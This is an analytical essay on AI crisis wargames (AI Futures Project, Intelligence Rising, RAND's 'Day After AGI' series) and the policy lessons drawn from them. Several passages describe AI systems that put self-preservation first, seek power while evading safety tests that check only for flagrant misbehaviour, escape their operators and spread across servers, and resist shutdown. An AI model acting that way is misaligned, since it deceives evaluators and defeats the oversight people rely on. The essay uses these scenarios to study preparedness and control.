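In Intelligence Rising, a dice roll determines whether the finished AI system is safe, whereas in the AI Futures Project's exercise a person plays the AI. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, by former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler, describes a session in which he took that role. About a dozen people took part, including people playing a US President and a chief of staff, and one man who represented the whole AI safety community.

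A facilitator from the project guides the session, and AI improves at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*, which has superhuman AI arriving by the end of 2027. Each round lasts 30 minutes and covers a few months. Players choose what their characters do, so the story can depart from both published endings. Adler began by rolling dice to determine his AI's values, and got a character that was not evil but would put its own preservation ahead of doing right by humanity.

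A treaty between the United States and China is much harder to sustain when a third party may prefer them to quarrel and both governments may be relying on that party for advice.

The project has also run variants in which one government is unusually competent and unusually alarmed about AI. A player who took part in two of them wrote that in one, similar to a scenario known as Plan A, the US government led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the other, "Optimal China", that government was China's, which considered both an AI catastrophe and American dominance unacceptable, and the AIs won easily.

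The player's explanation is that, without a deal, the United States could expect to win the race if it accepted some risk that AI would take over, while China could expect to lose. China would therefore have agreed to almost any American offer that gave it a share of the future. China made a counterproposal in the first game, but even economic partners such as Brazil didn't support it because they were afraid to oppose the United States. In "Optimal China", China itself asked for a pause, but it had nothing to offer the leading country, which wanted to carry on.

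If this is right, a pause depends much more on whether the leading country wants one than on how many other countries do. That is discouraging for diplomats in the other countries, but it also means that persuading one government could be enough to start talks. But the evidence is thin. The organisers wrote the American government's alarm into the scenario, so the easy victory shows what might happen if the leading country is willing, but not how likely that is. The AI's goals were also drawn at random, and a different draw could have changed either ending. "Optimal China" began only about nine months before superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. One of the organisers thought that China could have pushed for a deal earlier and more boldly.

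In the Chinese variant, American companies' safety tests failed to detect that the AI was seeking power, because they mainly checked for flagrant misbehaviour, which it avoided. A treaty that allowed work to resume once a system passed its tests would not have stopped this one. Missile strikes also destroyed much of the world's computing power, which made each month of Taiwan's chip production larger relative to what remained. Treaty inspectors who had been counting data centres would then have needed to monitor chip factories as well.

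It is hard to say whether a human player makes the AI too weak or too strong. Adler thinks his plans were probably all worse than a superintelligence's would be. The player in the two variants doubted that real AIs would be as persuasive as the ones in the exercise.

### Safety research that rivals can share

Companies in Intelligence Rising neglect safety research partly because the benefits go to everyone. A hypothetical research project that costs 6 and benefits each of three companies by 3 would be worth doing, because the total benefit is 9. But a company that pays for it alone loses 3 overall, while its rivals each gain 3 without paying. If the companies split the cost, each pays 2 and gains 1 overall, but each would still prefer the other two to pay.

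A government can get around this by funding the research itself, or by requiring companies with public contracts to contribute to it. Timing matters because company teams in the game tend to ask for safety money when they are already close to the top of the technology tree. A grant at that stage funds a hurried programme, and the company may not wait for the results.

Sharing the results with a foreign rival may be among the easier forms of cooperation. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) point out in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* that research on what AI systems can do is separate from research on making them safe, so rivals can cooperate on safety while limiting access to work that would improve performance. Companies already do some of this when they publish methods for testing models or for tracing where content came from.

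The separation is not perfect, because a method that makes a system follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, and a military might value it for the same reason. Even so, frequent theft in the game strengthens the argument for sharing safety research. If that research is already public, a rival that steals a model at least has a chance of running it safely.

### Who controls the companies

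An international agreement works only to the extent that a government can make its companies comply. Several American companies in the game act without the US government's knowledge, so a president who signs a treaty may not know that companies in California are already breaking it. Public–private partnership and nationalisation both deal with this problem by giving the state more say over the research.

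Partnership with a company is milder than nationalisation. The government offers money, contracts or protection from hackers in return for information and some influence over what the company builds. In the games, though, governments often used this influence to ask for autonomous weapons. Nationalisation gives the state full control, which removes a rival domestic developer and makes the state's promises more believable. It also puts the whole programme under leaders who may want to use it against another country, and direct races between states usually began this way.

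So public control makes it easier for a government to keep a treaty, but also to race. Which effect is stronger depends on what the government wants, and Intelligence Rising provides little evidence about that because its players bring their own ideas to the role. It would be reasonable to sign the treaty first, or at least to write limits on military use into the partnership, so that a government accepts some constraint before it gains the means to race.

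Technical offices would help with either choice, and with the shortage of ideas among government teams. Staff who understood the technology could tell ministers what the next generation of systems would probably be able to do, and could have a rule ready before it arrived. They could also negotiate verification terms and judge whether an inspection had found anything. They would need the authority to act on routine matters, because if they had to wait for the president's attention, they could act no sooner than the president.

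### Are such treaties realistic?

Shoker and colleagues observe that states are often reluctant to join security agreements that require much transparency about their capabilities. States are even less willing to limit those capabilities without a guarantee that their adversaries will do the same. France's Defence Ethics Committee, for example, advised the country to continue research on autonomy in weapons, partly to counter enemies that might develop such weapons. Verification requires the openness that worries governments, because an inspector who checks a data centre also learns something about how to attack it.

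Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, supports a similar warning. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the race between states and finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium when they play once. In an equilibrium, no side can gain by changing only its own choice. Root then adds risks that all sides share, such as misuse and misalignment, and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation.

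An example with invented numbers shows how shared risk can have this effect. Two states each decide whether to sabotage the other's AI programme. In the second row of the table, any sabotage damages the controls that keep AI safe, which lowers each state's payoff by 2.

| | Both hold back | One sabotages | Both sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared risk | 3 each | 4 for the saboteur, 0 for the other | 1 each |
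| Shared risk | 3 each | 2 for the saboteur, −2 for the other | −1 each |

Without the shared risk, each state does better by sabotaging, no matter what the other does, so both sabotage and each gets 1. With the shared risk, a state that expects the other to hold back should hold back too, because it gets 3 rather than 2. A state that expects sabotage should still sabotage, because it gets −1 rather than −2. Peace and sabotage are therefore both stable, and the result depends on what each state expects of the other.

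Both governments, then, must be worried about AI, and each must know that the other shares its worry and that the other knows this too. In a separate model of the race, RAND also calls for coordination mechanisms based on "common knowledge of the global risks". Players in Intelligence Rising share a risk from the start, because everyone loses if global stability falls to zero or a team deploys an unsafe system, but without this common knowledge many of them still defect.

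Some people reject the aim as well as the means. Sarah Kreps, in RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that accelerating AGI could improve stability. A pause could be dangerous if it kept two rivals evenly matched and nervous for years, each expecting the other to pull ahead. But going faster leaves less time for safety research, and the runner-up must decide sooner whether to attack.

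The facilitators favour treaties because the alternatives went badly in the games. War never helped, and a careful leader could still lose out to a thief or a less careful rival. No single team could fix these problems by behaving well, so the facilitators think rivals need some form of agreement. Their argument is strong within the world of the game, but the sceptics may still be right that a treaty would be hard to get.

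### Exercises as a confidence-building measure

If the outcome depends on what each side expects, it makes sense to work on those expectations before attempting a treaty. Confidence-building measures are steps that reduce hostility and make rivals more predictable to each other. During the Cold War and after, they included direct telephone lines between leaders, observers at military exercises, rules of conduct for opposing navies at sea, and exchanges of data on troop movements.

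Shoker and colleagues report on a workshop that OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab held to identify confidence-building measures for AI. Participants proposed crisis hotlines, incident sharing and joint table-top exercises, among other measures. Under the last proposal, playing through a crisis together is useful in itself, apart from any policy the organisers draw from it.

Suppose American and Chinese officials play a scenario in which AI agents have escaped and are running on servers in both countries. The Americans decide to disconnect a group of servers abroad, and the Chinese officials say they would have taken this for the start of a cyberattack. Both sides have now learned of a dangerous misunderstanding without showing each other a model or letting an inspector into a data centre, and they can agree on a warning to send before either side disconnects servers.

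Shoker and colleagues argue that such measures are easier to start than treaties because they are often voluntary, they can involve fewer parties, and governments can change or drop them as the technology develops. AI companies can also carry out some of them. A small measure may later grow into a formal rule, which is useful when trust is low.

The same looseness limits what a joint exercise can do. Officials may portray their government as more peaceful than it is, or use the session to learn how the other side would respond to an attack. Nothing they say binds the leaders who would make the decision. None of the named contributors to the proceedings worked for a Chinese institution, so the proposal came mostly from one side of the rivalry it is meant to calm.

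In Intelligence Rising, the result depends on what the person playing China believes about the Chinese government. Organisers of a joint exercise could also give the same scenario to Chinese officials and to the American players who usually stand in for them, then compare the treaties each group was willing to sign.

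## How does a two-hour crisis exercise produce policy proposals?

In Intelligence Rising, American and Chinese teams share a room and can bargain, cheat and attack each other. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, all the players advise the same President. They have no rival to negotiate with, so the exercise can't show how a treaty would fare. It mainly produces a list of things that experienced people wish the government had prepared before the crisis. Producing that list takes several steps, some of which RAND's analysts carry out after the two-hour session.

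### Why RAND starts from a crisis

The "Day After AGI" series is based on Smith and colleagues' expectation that US policy on AGI will develop through crises and specific incidents that demand a response. They think the government is unlikely to deal with AGI mainly by making policy in advance, because the effects could be very large and nobody knows what form they will take. The government can still prepare for these crises, much as it prepares for earthquakes without knowing when they will happen.

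In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) use history to argue for preparing for the worst. George W. Bush planned to reduce American commitments abroad until the attacks of September 11. Barack Obama was trying to leave the Middle East when the Arab revolutions drew him back in, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended the Biden administration's hopes of a stable relationship with Moscow. Officials could foresee many of the forces behind these events but had mostly not planned for their most difficult forms.

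A survey of experts gives the premise some support. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* reports on a Delphi study in which 24 US-based experts judged eleven categories of legal and policy measures over several rounds in early 2025. The experts were not very optimistic about most of the measures and grew more sceptical from round to round. The researchers concluded that comprehensive federal action against catastrophic AI risks was unlikely in the near term.

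Some people outside RAND plan on the same basis. The memo *You (Yes You) Need a February 2020 Checklist for AI Policy*, originally written for an event in early 2026, urges people in the field to prepare detailed actions for when AI suddenly becomes the most important issue in the world.

The premise is plausible, but it limits what the exercises can find. Players who meet after an attack has begun will ask for things that help at that point, such as analysts, backups and off switches. They have much less reason to propose safety standards for companies or liability rules, which might have made the attack less likely. An official who reads only the resulting list could easily conclude that preparing for AI mostly means preparing for emergencies. Chorev and Predd's examples are similarly limited, because in all of them a crisis did overturn a president's plans.

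### The two hours in order

A session has ten to sixteen players. In the Robot Insurgency runs, they formed the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who meet to agree on advice for the President. The facilitator played the National Security Advisor and chaired the meeting. Each player represented the interests of an office, such as the Treasury, but did not have to imitate anyone who had held it. In some other sessions of the series, players speak from their own experience instead.

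The organisers usually set the crisis 12 to 18 months ahead. They set the Robot Insurgency, which the first group played in spring 2025, sooner than that, in late 2025 or early 2026. They tell players to assume that politics and technology have changed little except where the scenario specifies otherwise, and that known weaknesses in computer systems are about as bad as they are today. This lets players draw on what they know about real agencies and laws. The drawback is that the scenario's AI is far more advanced than today's but the defences have not improved, which partly explains why many players thought current capabilities would be insufficient.

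In the first turn, an expert briefs the group on intelligence reports and public information, and the players can ask questions. The facilitator then leads them through their objectives, their options and the likely consequences. The players also receive courses of action from their fictional staffs, so they don't have to develop options from scratch.

The crisis changes in the second turn, usually for the worse but sometimes just in an unexpected direction. In the Robot Insurgency, the group learns about the rogue AI agents, whose aims nobody knows. The players get a second briefing and advise the President again. At the end, the facilitator asks them to look back at their earlier recommendations. A group that had called for military moves against China would now have to consider how to ask China for help.

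Some sessions end with backcasting, in which players work backwards from the crisis and discuss what could have prevented it or reduced the damage.

Working backwards was a standard part of RAND's original nuclear exercises. Millot and colleagues took each group through the day of a crisis, the day after nuclear weapons had been used, and finally "the day before", set months or years before the crisis. At each step the group wrote a memo to the President, which gave the researchers a record of what the group had agreed on.

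A fixed crisis lets researchers compare how different groups respond to roughly the same problem, but it doesn't show how an opponent would react to a group's advice. Millot and colleagues chose it over a game with two opposing sides because they feared that each game would develop differently and be hard to compare with the others, and that running it would distract the researchers from watching the players. They rejected a questionnaire partly because results in percentages might look more precise than they were.

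### From notes to findings

A dedicated notetaker records the capabilities and playbooks that players want, along with key issues, which are the judgements their advice depends on. After several runs, RAND analysts who watched the sessions search the notes for common points. Smith and colleagues drew seven key issues, seven capabilities and five playbooks from four runs of the Robot Insurgency.

In all four runs, players worried that more attacks might follow, and this worry led to one of the proposals. Players said the uncertainty would push them towards more aggressive responses and disruptive preventive measures. The analysts recorded the question of what similar attacks could come in the next few days as a key issue. To answer it, the government would have to find out quickly which weakness the attackers had used and how many other systems shared it. The analysts therefore concluded that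 the United States needs a way to analyse cyberattacks rapidly.

Analysts contributed part of the solutions to the problems that players raised. Notetakers are supposed to record the capabilities that players explicitly request and those that a discussion only implies. This is reasonable, since people in a crisis rarely speak in policy proposals. But if a player asks whether the government could turn off just the delivery drones, an analyst might infer a need for a national register of drones, agreements with their makers and a physical switch in each machine, even though the player only asked a question. Smith and colleagues often indicate when a need was implied, but they don't describe any check by someone who had not watched the sessions.

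They do say how many runs raised most points, which is more than the Intelligence Rising facilitators usually offer.

| Point that players raised | Runs, out of four |
|---|---|
| Investing in faster attribution of AI-enabled attacks | 4 |
| Shutting down selected machines and infrastructure | 4 |
| A back channel to China about rogue AI | 4 |
| Backups for critical infrastructure such as finance, food and health care | 4 |
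| Plans to develop AI for cyberdefence quickly | 4 |
| How the public would respond | 2 |
| Security and civil rights problems with shutdown switches | 2 |
| Communications that a rogue AI could not compromise | 1 |

These counts are a poor guide to importance, because exercises of this kind are partly a way to collect ideas, and a good idea may occur to only one person. Only one group pointed out that AI agents that had spread this far would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications. If that group was right, the government might be unable to use its back channel to China or reach the companies it needed to coordinate with, and several of the more popular proposals depend on those communications.

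### The four groups

The four groups differed a lot in experience.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former senior officials ("principals") | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 |

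Of the 50 players, 17 had worked in government and 33 took part as analysts. The fourth group had only current and former officials, while the third had one government staff member and eleven analysts, most of them junior. RAND invited officials from the Departments of War, State, the Treasury and Commerce, and from the intelligence agencies. It started with people whose offices had dealt with AI policy, then added people from agencies that AGI might affect and people other invitees recommended.

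When a group of officials and a group of mostly junior analysts both ask for faster attribution, the request is unlikely to come only from the habits of one agency or generation. It would help to know which groups raised the less common points, such as the danger to civil rights, but Smith and colleagues give only the number of runs.

The groups also lacked anyone to represent the companies that make robots, run power stations or build AI models, although most of the proposals would need their cooperation. All the participants were officials or analysts, and RAND found its outside analysts in universities and think tanks. The sample is also small, even by the standards of the series. For a later scenario about an AI-designed virus, Shenk and colleagues drew on ten exercises with 119 participants.

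### From an unknown attacker to no-regret actions

The players' request for faster attribution is the clearest example of how an exercise produces a proposal. It came from their dilemma over whether to confront China or cooperate with it. The table sets out their reasoning and adds terrorists, whom they also suspected. A few entries are filled in from what the players said about the other attackers.

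| Response | If China attacked | If terrorists attacked | If a rogue AI attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobilise to forestall Chinese moves around Taiwan | Favoured | Would drive away a partner | Would drive away a partner |
| Seek China's cooperation | Hard to combine with mobilising | Wanted, as part of a broad coalition | Urgent, to lock down networks |
| Strengthen the cyberdefences of infrastructure and military communications | Favoured | Favoured | Favoured |
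| Isolate data centres that may be compromised | Favoured | Favoured | Favoured |
| Plan how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles | Favoured | Favoured | Favoured |

In the first two rows, the right choice depends on who attacked, so the players wanted faster attribution. The last three rows list the no-regret actions, which the government can start before its analysts identify the attacker.

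The players also noticed that knowing where the agents came from might not be enough. They wanted to know who owned the agents and whether the attack was deliberate or accidental. If the agents had escaped the control of a Chinese laboratory, a correct report that the AI was Chinese could start a war with a government that was also trying to stop them. An attribution team would need to establish who, if anyone, was still directing the agents.

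Some of this result came from the exercise's design. Attribution came up in every run, but the organisers had withheld the attacker's identity in the first turn and explicitly invited the players to discuss attribution. The incompatibility of the responses is more informative, because the players had to work it out from what they knew about alliances and military planning.

The dilemma also suggests more than one remedy. A back channel to China might help even before anyone had identified the attacker, because the two governments could compare records of the attack and explain their military movements. China would presumably deny responsibility, guilty or not, so the channel would be most useful if it could be used to exchange evidence. The exercise offers little basis for choosing between spending on attribution and on the channel, since nobody played the Chinese officials who would have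 to respond.

A no-regret action can still do harm. Isolating a data centre could cut off a hospital or a payments system, and players asked for better estimates of the social and economic side effects of their emergency measures. Players could also wrongly label an action no-regret if their list of possible causes left out the real one. If a faulty software update had caused the damage, for example, cutting off data centres might delay the repair. Chinese commanders might also interpret stronger US military communications as preparation for war, in which case strengthening them would not be neutral between the possible causes.

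RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI also uses the phrase for investments made long before a crisis. In RAND's *Planning and Preparedness*, "no regret" investments are those that would benefit societies today whether or not a new risk appears. A backup power supply for a hospital passes this test because storms also cause blackouts. Isolating a suspect data centre doesn't, because it only makes sense once there is a reason for suspicion. A government that wants to act on the exercise before any crisis should start with items that pass both tests, such as better defences for power and water systems, which ordinary hackers already attack.

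### Shutting down the machines

In every run, the players wanted to shut down machines that the attackers might be using, but they soon came to doubt that the United States could do this on a large scale. They also worried about which systems to turn off, since an emergency shutdown of power and water could do as much harm as the attack. Their discussion moved towards shutting down only the most dangerous or most vulnerable systems.

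Unplugging machines in an AI crisis would require a lot of preparation. The players did not know which infrastructure was most at risk, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors, but it was too general for them to decide what to unplug. Private companies own or operate many of the machines, and foreign companies built some of them, so the government would need arrangements with both. Some players argued that off switches would have to be physically part of the machines, because an AI that had taken over a robot's software could ignore an order sent through that software.

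A calculation with invented numbers shows why this is difficult. For a shutdown to stop a robot, the government must know the robot exists, reach the company responsible for it, and get the order through a damaged network, and then the switch must work. If each step succeeds for 90% of the robots that passed the previous one, the shutdown stops 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of them. About a third would keep running, and these might include the ones the AI controlled most thoroughly. To stop 90% of the robots, each step would need to succeed about 97% of the time.

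In two runs, players raised concerns about security and civil rights. A switch that could stop thousands of vehicles would attract attackers because anyone who took control of it could stop ambulances and fire engines too. Someone would also have to decide when officials may disable private property, on what evidence, and how an owner could object. A government might be tempted to use the switches against a protest.

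These concerns arose in sessions that included backcasting. That makes sense, because players in the middle of an attack look for anything that will stop it, while players who imagine installing the switches years earlier have to consider the long-term effects of having them. With only four runs, this could be a coincidence, but it is a good reason to make backcasting a regular part of the exercise again, at least when organisers intend to recommend permanent powers.

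Interest in off switches has grown since. In August 2026, the office of Congressman Ted Lieu posted the article *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch*. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that companies can turn off individual servers, but powerful AI systems run across many computers and have no single off switch. Companies are therefore experimenting with layers of defences that detect suspicious behaviour, stop the agents and cut off the resources they need. OpenAI says it aims for fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe problems.

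A company can use these systems to stop an AI running on its own servers, but RAND's players faced agents that had already spread to other people's machines. A working company switch would make the Los Angeles scenario less likely, but it would be little use once the scenario had begun.

The players also suggested ways to attack the agents directly, from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a separate study by one of the analysts behind the exercise, examines the feasibility and risks of a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown and specialised AI tools for fighting the rogue system.

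### Requests without a budget

Unlike the teams in Intelligence Rising, RAND's players can recommend as much as they like without giving anything up. This makes it easier to gather ideas, but it also lets conflicts between them go unresolved. In all four runs, for example, at least some players wanted plans to keep developing AI for cyberdefence during the attack. Players also wanted to isolate suspect data centres, some of which might be doing that work, so anyone writing a playbook would have to decide which takes priority.

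In the two runs that discussed the public's role, some players thought civilians might help by destroying dangerous machines, as a kind of civil defence. Others replied that vigilantes could destroy equipment needed to end the crisis. The groups agreed only that the government would need effective messages for the public, and "public messaging strategies" went onto the list of playbooks. That heading makes the issue look more settled than it was, because nobody can write the messages without first deciding what people should do.

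Agreement across the runs is also harder to count because the organisers made small changes between sessions, including to the courses of action. If the first group had asked for targeted shutdowns and the organisers had then added that option to the staff papers, later groups would have been responding to a suggestion. Smith and colleagues don't list the changes, so readers can't tell whether this happened. Publishing the staff papers from each run would easily settle the question.

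None of this undermines the modest claim that informed people facing this crisis found these things missing. Millot and colleagues were similarly careful in 1993, saying their findings had no statistical relevance but had probably uncovered the major schools of thought in Washington. Smith and colleagues are waiting for many more runs of each scenario before judging which policies are best.

Some future runs may give players rapid attribution or better-protected infrastructure from the start, and others may give them a finished playbook to criticise. Criticising a playbook would be a harder test than asking players what they want, especially if the critics included people from the companies that would have to carry out the orders. For example, a grid operator could object that step three of a shutdown plan cuts power to the control room needed for step four, a problem that national security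 officials might never notice.

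## What do the crisis exercises recommend when they are read together?

In all four runs of the Robot Insurgency, players asked for faster attribution, but the organisers had hidden the attacker's identity from them. The request would carry more weight if players in a very different crisis also made it. RAND has now run enough scenarios for a rough comparison. Its players have faced a Chinese programme to build AGI within a year, a sudden Chinese lead in cyber power, an AI-generated virus, and a foreign campaign to turn Americans against AI. Several requests recur, and together they come fairly close to a framework. Some also conflict, which is easy to miss when reading one report at a time.

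### Finding out what an AI system can do

Two Moonshots begins with US intelligence agencies reporting that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within twelve months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company announces that it has already passed a threshold it considers AGI and asks the government for direct support. Predd and colleagues describe six runs of this scenario.

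The players had to judge both claims without a good way to check them, and the American company had an obvious interest in sounding successful. The players wanted the government to develop its own understanding of the most advanced AI systems, at home and abroad, and to be able to assess quickly whether reaching AGI first would give a country a lasting advantage.

Players who expected a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which the government could carry out only by bypassing its usual processes. How much time players thought they had depended on how they defined AGI. Someone who takes it to mean a system that can do most office work might expect years to pass before the military balance changes, while someone who takes it to mean a system that rapidly improves itself might expect weeks.

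Players also debated what was holding AI companies back. They often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, and they saw opportunities to give laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. Girven adds that the need to act very quickly came up across the six runs.

In Cyber Surprise, players had a similar problem with a rival's system. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, an article in the newsletter Faster, Please!, describes six sessions held in 2025 with RAND analysts, outside experts and, in some cases, former senior national security officials. In the scenario, US intelligence learns that China has built LING MAO, an AI system that can analyse and write code and fix weaknesses in it. The United States has long used such weaknesses to access Chinese networks, and it starts to lose that access as China fixes them at unprecedented speed.

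Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturing, banking and telecommunications. Others cripple networks in Taiwan just before a major typhoon. The evidence suggests Beijing is responsible but isn't conclusive. The culprit could also be an AI that has escaped its operators' control or a third party exploiting the confusion.

The players did not know how capable LING MAO was, or even how far comparable American models had progressed. The second finding is more useful for designing a governance framework, because the government could learn about American models in advance without spying.

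### Early warning and slow attribution

Viral Uplift begins after the accidental release of an AI-generated virus has led to a global pandemic, and several states and other groups are racing to acquire similar weapons. Shenk and colleagues report that participants gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. This might include testing hospital samples or wastewater for unfamiliar viruses. Such surveillance would be useful whether a virus came from an AI model, an ordinary laboratory or an animal, so a government could justify paying for it before settling any argument about AI.

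The participants disagreed more about how to prevent the next release. They debated whether AI was a "force multiplier" for biological threats or a "game changer", and whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on particular threat actors. The answer to the first question affects the second. If AI mainly speeds up weapons programmes that already exist, intelligence agencies can watch those programmes. If it lets many more people make a dangerous virus, there will be too many suspects to watch, and restricting the models becomes more attractive.

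However, restrictions may not work. According to a ThinkTankWeekly summary of Shenk and colleagues' work, the exercises indicated that containing advanced AI capabilities was probably infeasible. Participants therefore placed more emphasis on medical countermeasures, such as vaccines, and on partnerships with private companies.

RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games held between June 2025 and April 2026. Former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers played the President's senior advisers. In the scenario, China runs an information campaign that exploits Americans' anger about jobs lost to AI and their worries about its safety. The campaign then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure.

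Players struggled to identify who was responsible in time to respond, because the crisis mixed protest, foreign influence, hacking and sabotage. State and local officials might face such a crisis first, without clear communication with federal agencies. The players also thought ordinary diplomatic, economic and cyber responses might be inadequate. RAND recommends faster attribution, clearer legal authority, a designated lead for campaigns that cross state lines, and partnerships with AI developers before a crisis.

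The players concluded that the Chinese messages succeeded because the audience already distrusted the government and AI companies, rather than because the messages were convincing. This is plausible, but nobody played the audience, so it is best read as the players' opinion of American society, on which the organisers had based much of the scenario.

### Nine measures in one framework

The nine measures in the table come from separate accounts. RAND has not combined them into one framework, and neither RAND nor its players have endorsed the full set. Besides the four scenarios above, the table covers the Robot Insurgency and RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*, which draws on 26 games about economic disruption.

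"Proposed" means players or RAND's analysts asked for the measure. "Problem" means players ran into the difficulty but the account contains no matching proposal. A blank doesn't mean players rejected the measure.

| Measure | Two Moonshots | Cyber Surprise | Viral Uplift | Robot Insurgency | Societal Warfare | Economic games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government sight of advanced AI and its spread | Proposed | Problem | Proposed | Proposed | Proposed | Proposed |
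| Attribution | | Problem | | Proposed | Proposed | |
| Crisis triggers | | | Problem | | | Proposed |
| Legal authority | Problem | | | | Proposed | Proposed |
| Playbooks | | Proposed | Proposed | Proposed | Proposed | Proposed |
| Arrangements with developers | Proposed | | | Proposed | Proposed | Proposed |
| Resilient infrastructure | | Proposed | | Proposed | | |
| Public trust and communication | | | | Proposed | Proposed | |
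| Coordination with allies | | Proposed | | | Proposed | |

Players wanted to understand AI better in every scenario, including those without an attack, so improving that understanding has the strongest case for coming first. Attribution comes up only when it is unclear who carried out an attack.

The measures also depend on one another. Suppose a company finds that its new model can discover weaknesses in power-grid software faster than engineers can repair them. An existing agreement lets government evaluators test the model the same day. Their result crosses a threshold set in advance, which gives a named official the authority to make electricity companies disconnect the most exposed equipment. A playbook lists whom to call and in what order. Allies with the same equipment get a warning, and the public gets an explanation for the power cuts. If an attack comes anyway, investigators can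 compare it with records of what the model does. Without the testing agreement, officials might not learn about the problem until the power failed.

The combined recommendations still fall short of a complete framework because they include little enforcement. A voluntary partnership gives the government no remedy if a company refuses access or reports a problem a month late. The economic games led to proposals for playbooks that range from sharing information to emergency intervention in a dominant AI company, and these at least allow for the possibility that cooperation may fail. Governments would still have to make reporting a legal duty and set a penalty for ignoring it.

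### When should the emergency begin?

Triggers are the least developed part of the framework, although most of the other measures depend on them. In the clearest proposal, which comes from the economic games, RAND recommends emergency fiscal tools that lawmakers authorise in advance and that activate when job losses cross a threshold. Governments could write this rule fairly easily because they already measure employment, but a rule for a model that its developer describes as AGI is much harder to write.

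False alarms would be common if dangerous systems were rare. Suppose officials receive 10,000 warnings, of which 100 are true, and their test confirms 95% of the true warnings and 5% of the false ones. It will confirm 95 true warnings and 495 false ones, so only about 16% of the confirmed warnings are true. A second test with the same error rates would raise this to about 78%, provided its mistakes were independent of the first test's.

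This suggests having more than one trigger for action. After the first positive test, officials could take limited, reversible steps, such as calling in more evaluators or asking a company to postpone a release. They could save drastic steps, such as disconnecting data centres, for cases that a second team's test confirms. Waiting could allow more harm if the danger is real and moving quickly, so the second test would have to follow soon after the first. The second team would also need its own access to the system, because two teams that rely on the same faulty data from the developer will probably make the same mistake.

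### How much is the agreement worth?

RAND's largest study of losing control adds less independent support than its size suggests. The synthesis draws on 26 games played between June 2025 and February 2026. Its five scenarios were Cyber Surprise, Remote Control, Business and Civil Society, European Energy, and a second energy scenario set on the Korean Peninsula. The analysts asked what players would need when social legitimacy, economic stability and technical control could all collapse.

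Cyber Surprise also has its own report, and Business and Civil Society appears again in the economic synthesis, which covers overlapping dates. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games* draws on 17 games held in Europe or with European scenarios between October 2025 and February 2026, which could include some of the European Energy sessions. The same session may therefore have contributed to findings in two reports, and adding up the totals would overstate how many groups reached a conclusion.

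Some of the agreement also comes from the shared method. RAND's notetakers fill in a standard template, and playbooks are among the things they look for, which helps explain why they find demand for them in almost every exercise. A fairer test would let players propose anything, including new laws or no government action, and have someone outside RAND classify the answers.

RAND's *Inverted Rook* (2026), a wargame that isn't about AI, helps separate recommendations for crises in general from those specific to AI. In it, national security leaders, emergency managers and private infrastructure operators deal with failing banks, ports and power grids at home while the United States fights a war abroad. *Inverted Rook* also calls for playbooks, in this case to connect local action to national plans, and for clearer federal authority before a crisis.

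The recommendations for playbooks and legal authority are therefore not specific to AI. This could mean that the United States is badly prepared for any fast crisis that crosses several sectors, in which case the measures are worth having even if AGI never arrives. It could also mean that RAND's games tend to produce the same recommendations whatever the scenario. Either way, ordinary emergency plans are least likely to include visibility into advanced AI and arrangements with its developers, so these need the most work from AI specialists.

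### Sabotaging a rival or cooperating with it

Many players in Cyber Surprise wanted to act against LING MAO. Some argued for sabotaging it or exploiting American access to Chinese networks before that access disappeared. Others raised the possibility of an intelligence operation to acquire the model. Several described the choice as "use it or lose it" because they feared a lasting shift in the balance of power.

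In Two Moonshots, players who worried most about falling behind wanted to counter China's progress or accelerate America's, while those who worried more about safety would give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Players in the Robot Insurgency wanted a back channel to Beijing. A government could hardly do all of this at once, because Chinese officials who had just discovered American sabotage would have little reason to trust a message about a shared danger.

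Sabotage also conflicts with the players' wish to learn more about LING MAO, because an attack would probably reveal and end American agencies' remaining access to it. The players had to choose between damaging a system they did not understand and keeping their best means of understanding it. A playbook might usefully include a rule against using the last source of information for an attack, with an exception for an attack already in progress.

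Root gives another reason for caution. When he adds the possibility of a pre-emptive strike to his model of the race, competition intensifies and the situation becomes less stable. As in nuclear strategy, if each side fears losing its ability to strike, each has a reason to strike early and to expect the other to do the same.

Cooperation becomes harder as AGI approaches. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* presents a model in which two states first choose how closely to oversee their own AI industries. Then, in each period until AGI arrives, each state can comply with an agreement, race openly or cheat in secret. Near the end, little time remains to punish cheating, so the threat of punishment is a weaker deterrent.

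Suppose, to simplify, that restraint is worth 3 a year to each state, cheating brings a one-time gain of 10, and the other side ends the agreement as soon as it detects cheating. A state that cheats with five years left gives up 15 to gain 10, so it does better to comply, but with three years left it gives up only 9 and does better to cheat.

Two Moonshots places its players very near this end point. They first hear that China hopes to reach AGI within twelve months, and then that an American company may already have reached it. If the players find an understanding with China unattractive at that stage, that is weak evidence about whether the two countries could have come to one five years earlier.

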